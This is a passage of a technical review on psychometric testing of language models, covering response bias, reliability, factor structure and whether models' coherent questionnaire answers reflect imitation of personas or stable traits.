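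This supports part of the original claim about size. Greater variation in response bias would have lowered alpha on these scales, so it can't explain why alpha rose from the smallest to the largest Flan-PaLM model. The remaining explanations are stronger responses to the personas, less noise, or less variation in bias.

Serapio-García and colleagues have published their response data, so anyone can calculate the correlation between F and R across the 1,250 profiles for each model. A more complete test would be to run the same models both with personas and in their default state. If a model showed a clearly negative correlation across personas and a large bias without them, that would confirm the two findings are compatible.

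### What the decomposition leaves out

The method removes only a preference for one end of the scale or for one labelled option. A model that always describes itself favourably will agree with "I make people feel at ease" and disagree with "I insult people". Its answers move in opposite directions on the two kinds of item, so the method counts self-flattery as trait. Meyer and colleagues point this out. The method also does not detect a tendency to choose the middle of the scale or extreme answers in both directions.

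Base PaLM's alphas may have been negative because its ratings rose and fell together regardless of the items' content, as suggested earlier. This explanation is still untested because the panel contained no base models. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether instruction tuning reduces response bias.

It is also unclear what a lack of trait differences would mean for language models. Items such as "I like to go to parties" are written for respondents with a body and a social life. Models might have stable dispositions that these items miss, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have none.

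Some evidence for such differences comes from *Machine individuality*, a study of word ratings by Kriegmair and Wulff (2026). Wulff also co-wrote the study of 56 models. Ten tuned models each rated more than 100,000 words five times on 14 dimensions, including how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. The repeated ratings allowed the researchers to divide the variance into four parts: the models' shared view of a word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular reaction to each word, and random variation between repeats.

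Models' particular reactions to words accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's unusual ratings on one dimension were partly predictable, and its own ratings on the other 13 dimensions predicted them better than another model's ratings did.

The equation for questionnaire answers treats a stable reaction to one item as noise, because the other items on the scale don't share it. With only one answer per item, a tester can't distinguish that reaction from random error. The word ratings show that models can differ consistently in how they respond to content even after general bias is removed, but they don't show that these differences form traits. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict how models behave. A tester could apply the same four-way division to questionnaire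 data by collecting repeated answers to every item.

### Checks to run on a reliability figure

1. Count the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in each scale and state whether alpha uses recoded answers. On a balanced scale without recoding, bias raises alpha and the trait lowers it. Sühr and colleagues don't say whether they recoded before calculating their persona alphas, which makes those figures harder to interpret.

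2. Calculate F and R for every respondent before recoding, and publish the trait and bias estimates along with the usual score. List any model that gives the same answer to every item.

3. Correlate F and R across respondents and convert the result to a bias share. For the confidence interval, resample whole persona descriptions, as for alpha, or whole developers in a panel of models. Report the variances of trait and bias as well, because a high share can simply mean that the respondents have similar traits.

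4. Compare random sets of ten forward-keyed items with random sets of five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed ones. If the items have equal variances, bias makes up nine-tenths of the difference between the two mean correlations. For example, means of 0.40 and 0.10 would attribute 27% of the variance in a single answer to bias and 13% to the trait.

5. Reverse the order of the response scale on half the items, so that 1 means "very accurate" and 5 means "very inaccurate", and rotate which half. Meyer and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. Reversing the scale on every item did not help in their study, because a preference for high numbers still pushes all the answers the same way. Mixing the two directions should cancel that preference, but only reverse-keyed items can reveal a preference for the word "accurate".

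6. Run the same models with and without personas, and report bias for both. Alpha across personas can be excellent while a constant bias shifts every answer, and that bias will distort any score from a questionnaire with mostly forward-keyed items.

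## Comparing the structure of model answers with human answers

A model's answers can have excellent alphas and still be unlike those of any group of people. Before calling the answers human-like in structure, a tester also needs to check whether the items group into the expected traits, whether the traits relate to one another as they do in people, and whether the answers are as spread out as people's. A model can pass one of these checks and fail another.

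### Factor loadings and congruence

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many items with a few unobserved variables, called factors. An item's *loading* is the strength of its relation to a factor. If two standardized items load on the same factor at 0.7 and 0.6, and on no other factor, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Exploratory factor analysis estimates loadings that reproduce the observed correlations, without using the scoring key. A tester can then check whether, for example, the extraversion items load on one factor.

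Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings from two samples. If a and b are an item's loadings in people and in a model, then

φ = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

A value of 1 means that the two sets of loadings are proportional. Researchers conventionally call the similarity between two factors fair if the value is from 0.85 to 0.94, and treat the factors as identical if it is 0.95 or more. In the example below, only the first two of the four items belong to the factor in human answers.

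| Source | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | φ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |

For Model A, φ rounds to 1.00, although its answers to the items correlate more strongly with each other than people's do. Model B doesn't distinguish the items at all and still gets 0.80. Mismatched loadings can give even higher values when every item loads on the factor. If people's loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and a model's are in the reverse order, φ is 0.94. A tester can therefore conclude little from a high φ without knowing what value would arise by chance.

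### Measurement invariance

Congruence concerns the pattern of loadings. Comparing a model's average score with people's requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in both samples. Psychologists test for it in three steps: the items must group in the same way (configural invariance), have the same loadings (metric invariance), and have the same intercepts, or expected answers at a fixed level of the trait (scalar invariance).

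Suppose that people's answers to "I like to go to parties" follow 3.0 + 0.8 × extraversion, where 0 is average extraversion, and a model's answers follow 2.2 + 0.8 × extraversion. The loadings match, but the model answers 0.8 points lower at every level of extraversion, perhaps because it does not go to parties. Its low score on this item would therefore not show that it is introverted. If the model's answers followed 3.0 + 0.3 × extraversion instead, metric invariance would fail, and a one-point difference on the item would reflect a larger difference in extraversion in the model's sample than in the human one.

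Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried to test invariance in their study of simulated Lithuanian employees. They left the test out of their results because the confirmatory factor models, which fix the grouping of items in advance, did not converge reliably at their sample size. They therefore compared average scores between models and people without establishing invariance.

### Size, tuning and the five factors

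The most direct evidence that larger models have a factor structure closer to that of humans comes from an exploratory analysis by Serapio-García and colleagues. More than 72% of the items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral's reliability was still excellent, so a model's individual scales can appear reliable even when more than half of the items don't load on the expected factor.

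These percentages are hard to interpret without the percentage for people in an identical analysis. With five factors, random assignment would put about 20% of items on the expected factor, and somewhat more once the analyst had matched factors to traits. The loadings are also unstable, because the personas were far from independent and most of the variation came from 50 descriptions, far fewer than the 300 items.

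Sühr and colleagues found no clean five-factor structure in any of their three models, even when personas supplied the variation. The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 72% of 300 items fall on the right factor, up to 84 do not, and few psychologists would call that structure clean. Sühr and colleagues tested whether the human structure holds, while the percentages show which models come closer to it, so larger models could come closer without reproducing it.

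A simpler check than factor analysis is to correlate trait scores on the IPIP-NEO with those on the BFI. In the resulting table, the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait should be the largest in its row and column. All five traits met this criterion for Flan-PaLM at 62 and 540 billion parameters and for Llama 2-Chat 70B, but only three did for the smallest model in each family. Serapio-García and colleagues list Mixtral 8x7B Instruct both among the models where all five traits met the criterion and as a model where only two did. The second mention probably refers to Mistral 7B Instruct.

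The researchers conclude that instruction tuning matters more than model size for the relations between personality and other characteristics. Openness correlated positively with creativity in the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 8B, as it does in people, but negatively in the base PaLM 62B, which has almost eight times as many parameters.

### More coherent than people

Serapio-García and colleagues counted a criterion correlation as valid if it matched or exceeded the human one, so a model could pass even if its answers linked two traits more strongly than human answers do.

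*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured this excess using data from 816 Chinese participants who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others on subjects such as stress, resilience and coping. The researchers gave each model one participant's 20 Big Five answers at a time, and the model predicted that person's answers to every item on the other questionnaires. They tested versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B.

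The models' answers had a mean alpha of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the participants' answers, and were more consistent on 16 of 18 scales. The correlations between scales followed the human pattern closely but were too strong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the human correlations explained 92% of the variation in the model's correlations, with a slope of 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.30 would correspond to about 0.43 in the model. Every model had a slope above 1. Gemini's slope stayed at 1.42 when it predicted each item separately, so carry-over from earlier answers was not the cause.

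Liu and colleagues explain the excess by comparing the models to "idealized participants". People misread items, lose concentration and answer according to their mood. This random error weakens the correlation between two scales:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

If both reliabilities are 0.75, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.30. Respondents who answered without error would show a correlation of 0.40, and the slope would be 0.40/0.30, or 1.33. On this account, the models reproduce the relations that psychologists would find if people answered without error.

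The researchers give three pieces of evidence. When they corrected the human correlations for unreliability, the models' slopes fell to around 1. When they kept only the 309 participants who had not rushed, the human correlations became stronger. And when they added random noise to the predictions of a linear regression, its slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12.

This evidence partly supports the explanation. Human error weakens correlations, but the correction was applied only to the human data. The models' alphas averaged 0.87, so their correlations were slightly weakened too. In a rough calculation from the average alphas, the slope among Gemini's predicted scales falls from 1.41 to 1.06 when only the human data are corrected, and to about 1.22 when both sets are corrected. The larger models in Hsu and colleagues' study also kept slopes above 1 after a correction for unreliability. Removing the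 rushed participants raised the human correlations by only about 8%, compared with the 42% gap.

An ordinary regression trained on the participants' data exaggerated correlations about as much as the language models did, so the effect doesn't require an idealized understanding of people. It can arise whenever someone predicts many scores from the same limited information. If stress correlates at 0.5 with neuroticism, resilience correlates at −0.5 with it, and the two are related only through neuroticism, then stress and resilience correlate at −0.25 in people. Predictions of both from neuroticism alone would correlate at −1, even if every questionnaire were perfectly reliable, because the predictions leave out real differences between people as well as errors in their answers.

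A good prediction should leave out what can't be inferred from the available information. Models with steeper slopes also predicted the participants' scores better, with average correlations from about 0.37 to 0.44 in the five models for which the researchers list figures. A model's answers can therefore be the best available predictions for individuals and still imitate a sample poorly. The study did not vary model size, and the researchers name scale as a possible cause of the differences between models that future work could test.

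### Thirty-seven models and 263 employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave models less information and compared more properties of the answers. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 items in spring 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown. The items measured attitudes to change at work, engagement with that change, general work engagement, and work performance. The researchers gave 37 recent models the profiles of 100 of these employees. Each profile listed facts such as age, education, managerial role and sector, along with the person's ratings of how intense and how personally relevant the changes at work were. It included none of the person's answers to the 68 items.

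They combined five comparisons into a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match:

similarity = 0.25 × distribution + 0.25 × correlation + 0.20 × reliability + 0.20 × mediation + 0.10 × group differences

*Distribution* measures how closely the model's answer frequencies match the human ones. *Correlation* compares the pattern of correlations among all 68 items, and *reliability* compares alpha on the attitudes questionnaire. *Mediation* concerns one indirect effect. In the human data, people with more positive attitudes to change rated their own performance higher, partly because they were more engaged in their work, and this indirect effect was 0.16. *Group differences* checks whether contrasts such as managers against other staff have the same direction and about the same size as in the human data.

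The researchers compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical procedure that copies how often people choose each answer and how strongly the items correlate, then generates artificial answer sheets. They fitted it to the answers of the 163 employees whose profiles the models did not receive. The last column below shows the score recalculated without mediation, with the remaining weights rescaled to add up to 1.

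| Source of answers | Similarity | Correlation | Mediation | Similarity without mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 employees | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| MiniMax M3 (best model) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (second) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The best model, MiniMax M3, only equals the copula, a procedure that contains no language model. Its lead over the other models depends on a near-perfect mediation score, which is higher than the real employees' score. This component is noisy, because an error of 0.15 in the indirect effect lowers the score from 1 to 0.71, and a sample of 100 people can easily miss the full sample's indirect effect by that much. MiniMax M3's match may therefore be partly luck. When mediation is excluded, the copula scores higher than every model.

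A more favourable interpretation is that the best of the models matched the copula without any data from the survey, whereas the copula was fitted to 163 real answer sheets. But in a test with six models, adding three real employees' answers to the prompt left average similarity almost unchanged, at 0.66.

The models' answers were also easy to tell apart from human answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained classifiers to do this and measured how often they correctly ranked a random pair of answers, one human and one generated, where guessing would score 0.5. The median model scored 0.99 and the hardest to detect scored 0.97, but the classifiers could not distinguish the copula's answers from human ones.

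### Narrow spread and blurred scales

The clearest difference was that the models' answers varied less than the employees' answers. Within a single respondent's answers, the standard deviation across items was 1.19 points for employees and 0.79 for the models, which overused the midpoint and avoided the ends of the scale. Answers to the same item also varied less across simulated employees than across real ones. For the median model, the standard deviation across respondents was 0.55 times the human figure on performance items and 0.47 times on work-engagement items.

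Removing random error from the answers would also narrow their spread, but probably not by this much. The employees' alpha of 0.93 on the 17 work-engagement items corresponds to a mean inter-item correlation of about 0.44. If each answer kept only the part it shares with the other items, its standard deviation would be about √0.44, or 0.66, of the human value. The models' standard deviation was 0.47 of the human value, which suggests that they removed real differences between people as well as error.

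Thirty employees rated the item "I don't like changes" at 2.07 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. GPT-5.4 mini answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs, which nearly matched the average but showed almost none of the variation. Across 31 models, the simulated answers correlated at only 0.05 with the real answers of the same people, but at −0.72 with one line of the profile, the person's rating of how relevant the changes were to them. In the full human sample, the correlation between that rating and answers to the item was −0.14. If one line of the profile drives a model's answers to every item about change, those answers will agree closely with one another whoever the person is.

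Alpha was above the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute this to the narrow spread of the models' answers, but spread alone can't be the reason, because halving every answer's distance from its item's average leaves correlations and alpha unchanged. Alpha rises only if item-specific variation shrinks proportionally more than the variation that items share.

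Subscales were also harder to tell apart in the models' answers than in people's. The researchers compared the correlations between the items of two subscales with those inside each subscale. A ratio above 0.85 (the HTMT criterion) means that the subscales are barely distinguishable. The ratio exceeded 0.85 for 4 of 12 pairs in people and for an average of 67% of pairs in the models. In addition, four of the seven indirect effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero among the employees were significant in the models' pooled answers.

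The similarity score hardly drops when a model's correlations are stronger than people's. Its correlation component compares patterns, so a model whose correlations were all 1.5 times as strong as people's could still score 1. The reliability component subtracts the difference in alpha between the model and people. Because the human alpha was 0.92, even a model with an alpha of 1 would lose only 0.08, and all 37 models scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on this component. But with 18 items, an alpha of 0.92 corresponds to a mean correlation between items of 0.39, while an alpha of 0.96 corresponds to 0.57.

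### Congruence compared with chance

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė extracted three factors from each questionnaire and calculated Tucker's coefficient between the models' loadings and the employees'. To find the chance level, they shuffled the item labels in a model's loadings 500 times and recalculated the coefficient each time.

| Questionnaire | Mean congruence | Mean chance level | Models above chance |
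|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |

On work engagement, ten models did no better than chance, although the average congruence was the highest of the four and would conventionally count as fair. On work performance, the seven models not above chance had no usable factor solution, and the other 30 beat chance easily. MiniMax M3 had the highest similarity score, which did not include factor structure, but was at chance on engagement with change.

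The chance level for work engagement seems to be high because the items all load in one direction with similar strength, so shuffling them changes little, as in the example with the reversed loadings. The researchers attribute it to the questionnaire's 17 items and three factors, but the performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors and a chance level of only 0.37. The performance questionnaire mixes good work with counterproductive behaviour, and its general factor is the weakest of the four in people. Questionnaires with clearly different parts therefore give a much stricter test of whether a model reproduces the human factors.

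### Whether size or capability predicts similarity

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did not analyse model size, but their full results allow some size comparisons within model families. The models' size order below is inferred from their names and places in each product line, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. The last column leaves out mediation, as before.

| Model | Similarity | Correlation | Mediation | Similarity without mediation |
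|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

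Total similarity does not rise consistently with model size. The full-sized GPT-5.4 comes last in its family because its indirect effect was far too strong, so it received no credit for the mediation component. Without that component, similarity rises steadily from nano to the full model. The Claude and Gemini models barely differ once mediation is removed.

GPT-5.4 mini's high total is also misleading. A tester who saw only the total would have picked this model over GPT-5.4, but it produced six of the seven indirect effects that were absent in people and had no usable factor solution on three of the four questionnaires. A regression trained on its answers also gave the worst predictions of real employees' performance among all 37 models.

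Capability doesn't predict similarity well either. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.7 (0.74 against 0.79), and GLM-5.2 scored below GLM-5.1 (0.64 against 0.71). More reasoning time raised similarity for three of six models and lowered it for the other three, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

These results don't refute the earlier finding that larger tuned models have a clearer structure, because the panel contains no base models and few small ones. Most of the gains in the older comparisons were between models that struggled to answer coherently and models that could. Beyond that point, stronger correlations can move models away from the human data, as they did for Hsu and colleagues' larger models. A fair test of size would give the same profiles to base and tuned versions of one open family, starting below 1 billion parameters. It would report the slope of the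 correlations and the spread of the answers separately, so that excess coherence would not be mistaken for a closer match to human answers.

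## How coherent answers can arise by imitation

Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer nine questionnaires as each of 816 Chinese participants, and found that the correlations among its answers closely followed those among the participants' own. One model can't have 816 personalities, so the coherence of its answers must come largely from imitation. It is less obvious how imitation produces coherent answers, and whether it also explains why larger and instruction-tuned models do better.

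At least four processes could make answers coherent without a trait. They can operate together, but they predict different patterns.

| Source of coherence | Expected effect of size or tuning | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Item meaning | Alpha rises as models get better at judging which statements agree and which conflict | Equally coherent answers where wording reveals little about how items relate |
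| Playing a described person | Alpha rises with reading comprehension | Equally coherent answers from models that misunderstand the description |
| Familiar questionnaires | Alpha rises most on well-known questionnaires, if larger models remember more of their training text | The same rise on newly written items |
| Desirable answering | Tuning raises alpha and makes traits harder to tell apart | Traits separate as alpha rises |

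### Items that overlap in meaning

Someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will almost certainly rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) use this example in *Predicting Survey Responses* to introduce their semantic theory of survey response. They argue that answers to many questionnaires correlate mainly because the items overlap in meaning. A person who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", and such pairs raise alpha.

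The researchers used two text algorithms to estimate how much the questionnaire items overlapped in meaning. One learned from newspaper and business articles which words occur in similar contexts, and the other used WordNet, a database of word meanings. The researchers then checked how much of the variation in the correlations between people's answers to the items these estimates explained in four Norwegian samples.

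| Sample | Explained by wording | Explained by wording and scale membership |
|---|---|---|
| 1,649 respondents at a financial company, leadership | 79% | 86% |
| 255 research-agency employees, leadership and motivation | 53% | 68% |
| 981 armed-forces employees, leadership and job attitudes | 47% | 87% |
| 5,332 business students, Big Five | 0.4% | not reported |

The abstract reports 60–86%, but the highest figures depend on including each item's scale in the statistical model. The algorithms also couldn't reliably distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so for the leadership questionnaire, the researchers used theory to decide which correlations should be negative.

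The wording of the items explained almost nothing in the Big Five test. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, since personality test developers try to avoid near-synonyms. The algorithms' difficulty recognizing opposite meanings may also have contributed, because a Big Five questionnaire contains many opposites.

*Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales* (Hommel and Arslan, 2025) supports that suspicion. Hommel and Arslan started with a general language model that represents each sentence as a list of numbers and scores the similarity of two sentences from −1 to 1. It scored "I am the life of the party" as 0.32 similar to "I make friends easily" and 0.35 similar to "I keep in the background". The scores reflected the topic all three sentences share, but not the opposite meaning of the last one.

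Hommel and Arslan first retrained the model on about 570,000 sentence pairs to teach it that contradictory sentences should have negative similarity. They then trained it on the correlations between people's answers for about 74,000 pairs of questionnaire items. On a separate set of items, mostly about personality, its predictions explained 4% of the variation in human correlations before retraining and 45% afterwards. On a more varied set, which 387 Americans answered for the study, the figures were 11% and 35%.

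The retrained model had learned from people's answers how wording relates to correlations, so its success doesn't come from wording alone. But it had not trained on the test items, and it had no respondents to simulate. Its predicted alphas still had a correlation of 0.85 with the human values across 57 real scales and 200 random groups of items. For the real scales alone, whose alphas vary much less, the correlation was 0.64.

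Chat models can also estimate how questionnaire items relate to each other. In *Can AI Understand Human Personality?*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus estimate the correlations between 249 pairs of personality items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". Both models were more accurate than the vast majority of the 254 lay people and 272 psychology academics tested. The academics' median estimates were more accurate than the models' on most measures, but each of those medians combined at least 18 people's guesses, while each model's estimate combined only three runs. The models were also instructed to reason step by step about the psychology involved, so the result doesn't show whether they use what they have learned about these relationships when they rate a single item.

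Some of this knowledge concerns people more than language. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, point out that people's attitudes are often correlated even on dissimilar topics. GPT-4o reproduced the correlations among the varied attitudes they studied, and it could predict some of a person's attitudes from others.

Much of the effect of instruction tuning could come from a better grasp of what the items mean. A base model that picks up an item's topic but not its direction would give similar ratings to "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", which would produce the negative alphas of base PaLM 62B. Serapio-García and colleagues note that instruction tuning greatly improved PaLM's natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. Hommel and Arslan used the same kind of task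 to teach their model about opposites. This explanation is speculative, but a tester could check it by asking each model whether pairs of items contradict each other.

However, item meaning alone can't explain the persona results. In the semantic theory, the answer to one item constrains the answers to the next, but Serapio-García and colleagues put each item in a fresh context, so a model had no earlier answer to match. The link between "talkative" and "parties" doesn't determine whether both items should be rated high or both low, so that information had to come from the persona description.

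### Playing a described person

Every persona prompt in that study explicitly instructed the model to imitate someone, with the words "respond in a way that matches this description". In one example, the model has to rate "I value cooperation over competition" as the animal-shelter worker who loves mushroom ravioli, whose description doesn't mention cooperation. A model might infer that someone who looks after animals is kind, and then rate all the items about kindness a little higher. The better it is at drawing such inferences and applying them to each item, the higher its alpha.

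Liu and colleagues found some evidence of how this works in the reasoning that models wrote out before answering as a participant. The models first turned the participant's 20 Big Five ratings into a short personality summary, then used the summary to answer the new items. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, so the researchers also ran a more direct test by giving a model the summary in place of the ratings. Its answers matched the human correlations about as well as with the ratings alone, and the match improved when the model had both.

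If one summary shapes all of a persona's answers, those answers will be coherent, and perhaps more coherent than a real person's. The models also reproduced the human correlations much better than a measure of semantic similarity did, so they were doing more than matching words. Liu and colleagues call this genuine psychological reasoning. Even if they are right, the models are reasoning about someone else, just as a novelist can write a convincingly anxious character without being anxious.

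To explain their results, Serapio-García and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the mechanisms behind instruction following and language understanding also help models emulate personality traits. To support this hypothesis, they compare their findings with published benchmark results for the same model families.

Tuning improved PaLM's reading comprehension, its question answering, and the consistency of its questionnaire answers. The tuned Flan-PaLM 8B gave more reliable and valid answers than the much larger base PaLM 62B, and the tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B did better than base Llama 2 70B. Among tuned models, the larger ones had better reading comprehension and gave more reliable answers.

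This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not calculate the correlation between benchmark scores and reliability across models. Larger models in a family improve at many things at once, so arithmetic scores might have correlated with alpha just as well. Flan-PaLMChilla offers a slightly better test because it is the same size as Flan-PaLM 62B but was trained on almost twice as much text. Its base model was slightly better at some reasoning tasks. Serapio-García and colleagues report no discernible difference in reliability or validity between the two tuned models, although Flan-PaLMChilla separated the traits better.

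In an appendix, they also suggest two possible reasons why base PaLM 62B combined low alphas with high omegas. Some items may have been so "easy" or "difficult" for the model that it answered them with all 5s or all 1s, or it may have misunderstood what some items were about. Unequal difficulty can lower alpha, but it can't make alpha negative unless some items are also negatively correlated. Misunderstanding is therefore the more promising explanation, particularly if the model misread the direction of the reverse-keyed items.

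A better test of the comprehension hypothesis would be to ask each model factual questions about the personas, such as whether a person described as "usually very shy" is likely to enjoy meeting strangers. If comprehension causes the gains, scores on these questions should predict alpha among models of the same size, and size should add little to the prediction after controlling for comprehension.

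### Familiar questionnaires

The questionnaires may also have been in the models' training data, which researchers call contamination. Lin notes that items from the Big Five Inventory appear word for word in text collected from the web. A model also trained on the IPIP-NEO's public scoring key could have learned which items measure extraversion and which of those are reverse-keyed.

Lin argues that contamination can make answers look misleadingly coherent, citing Gao and colleagues (2025) and Peereboom and colleagues (2025) for evidence that the coherence can disappear when prompts depart from familiar wording. Lin also suggests that GPT-3.5's unusually steady Big Five answers may reflect stable associations with familiar items. However, steady answers are not necessarily coherent, and a model can also fail on unfamiliar wording because it interprets the new version less accurately.

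A model probably doesn't need to have seen a questionnaire before to predict how its items relate. According to IT Edge News' *ChatGPT Can Generate Personality Tests and Predict Human Responses, Study Finds*, GPT-4 predicted people's average answers to newly generated questionnaires and the correlations between questions. One questionnaire drew on a psychiatric manual and another on astrology. Nobody had taken the questionnaires yet, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the results.

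The new items may still have resembled old ones. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4 wrote personality-style items even when the researchers gave it an oven manual, which suggests that it defaults to a familiar type of question. The researchers also caution that predicting average answers doesn't show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

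Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested the models in their Lithuanian study for verbatim recall and found little. That makes simple copying less likely, but a model can learn that two statements belong together without being able to recite either.

Contamination is also a poor explanation for persona results. A model can learn from a published scoring key that "I am the life of the party" belongs with other extraversion items, but not how the persona who loves ravioli would answer it. Familiarity with the questionnaire could help a model apply a persona consistently, but it can't explain why different personas answer differently.

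A tester could measure how much familiarity with the published items contributes by writing new items with the same meaning and keying, having people confirm that the new items work equally well, and giving both sets to small and large models. If alpha rises with model size by the same amount on both sets, familiarity doesn't explain the rise.

### Answering as a good assistant

A request to rate "how accurately this describes you" looks like a personality test, and a model may give flattering answers. Lin traces this tendency to preference training, which can reward agreeable and socially desirable responses. The model would then describe itself as kind, organized, calm, sociable and curious at once.

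A single habit of this kind can raise consistency within each trait while making the traits harder to tell apart. Suppose that, after recoding so that high values are always favourable, each answer is the sum of three independent parts:

answer = trait + favourability + error

The trait part is specific to one trait, while favourability affects every item on the questionnaire. Let their variances across respondents be T and G, and let E be the error variance of each item. For a scale of k items,

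alpha = (T + G) / (T + G + E/k)

correlation between two different traits = G / (T + G + E/k)

Favourability appears in both numerators, so increasing G raises both figures. In the next table, each scale has ten items, T is 0.2 and E is 0.8. The matching correlation is between the scale and a second ten-item test of the same trait.

| | No favourability (G = 0) | Favourability (G = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
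| Alpha | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Matching correlation | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Non-matching correlation | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Gap | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Adding favourability raises alpha from barely acceptable to good and improves agreement with the second test, but it also lowers the gap below the 0.40 standard for discriminant validity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's high alphas and poorly separated traits fit this pattern.

Like response bias, favourability affects alpha only if it varies between respondents. It might vary because some persona descriptions are warmer than others, or because some developers trained their models harder to be agreeable. Lin says that near-maximum answers to desirable items inflate the correlations between items, but uniformly high answers can't do that by themselves.

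Desirable answering can't explain the whole effect of size either. Between Flan-PaLM 62B and 540B, alpha rose but the average non-matching correlation fell, whereas growing favourability would have raised that correlation. In Llama 2-Chat, the correlation rose between 7 and 13 billion parameters and then fell at 70 billion, so favourability may have contributed to the effect of the first increase in size but not the second. Google tuned Flan-PaLM without preference training, so its high alphas must have another source.

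A tester can check whether a model tends to give flattering answers about itself by adding items that are desirable but unrelated to the Big Five, such as "I have good taste in music". If ratings of these items rise and fall with the scores on all five traits, some of the apparent consistency comes from that tendency.

### What imitation explains

Role-play, with the help of item meaning, explains most of the persona results, including why tuned models have much higher alphas than base models and why alpha tends to rise with size. It also explains why separation between traits improves later than consistency, since roughly sorting personas into appealing and unappealing people takes less understanding than working out that someone is organized but unfriendly. Role-play can also explain why models' answers are often more coherent than people's.

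Imitation explains stable response biases less well. Meyer and colleagues found that models without personas differ mainly in how much they favour one end of the scale or one labelled option. A good imitator of people would show about as much bias as people do, and would answer opposite items in opposite ways. A model without a persona may have nobody in particular to imitate, but then imitation doesn't explain its answers. The biases don't support the trait interpretation either because, though stable, they have little to do with the items' content.

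If coherent answers count as good imitation and incoherent answers as bad imitation, no result could count against the imitation explanation. One way to make it testable is to give the model a persona, then ask it to rate how accurately each item describes "you" in one condition and "this person" in the other. If imitation is the whole explanation, alpha should be about the same in both. A clearly higher alpha for "you" would suggest that answering in the first person adds something to the model's understanding of the character.

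### How imitation could produce a trait

The best argument for imitation is that a model can answer coherently without having the trait being measured. The same model can answer consistently as a shy person and then as an outgoing one, and a program can predict which items will correlate without any respondents. On this view, a high alpha shows that a model understands the questionnaire and the character. Lin adds that some traits depend on things nobody has established in language models. Human anxiety, for example, involves a persistent self and a body that threats can harm.

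Supporters of the trait interpretation can reply that people also use the meaning of items when they fill in a questionnaire. A shy person has to understand that parties involve meeting people before their answer to an item about parties can reveal their shyness. Any respondent has to understand the items for a questionnaire to measure a trait, so evidence that models understand them can't show that the models lack the trait.

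Role-play has part of the causal structure required of a trait. Under the criterion from Borsboom and colleagues, changes in an attribute must cause changes in the score. A persona description meets that condition because changing it changes the answers to many items together. But the description is part of the prompt, and its influence normally ends when the tester removes it.

Training could make a similar influence permanent. Developers train chat models on examples of how a helpful assistant responds, and the model learns to produce that character's responses without a description in the prompt. If this character shaped what the model did across unrelated tasks, it would be a trait in the sense of a lasting disposition, even though the model acquired it through imitation. Children's politeness is likewise a real trait, even though they learn it partly by copying adults.

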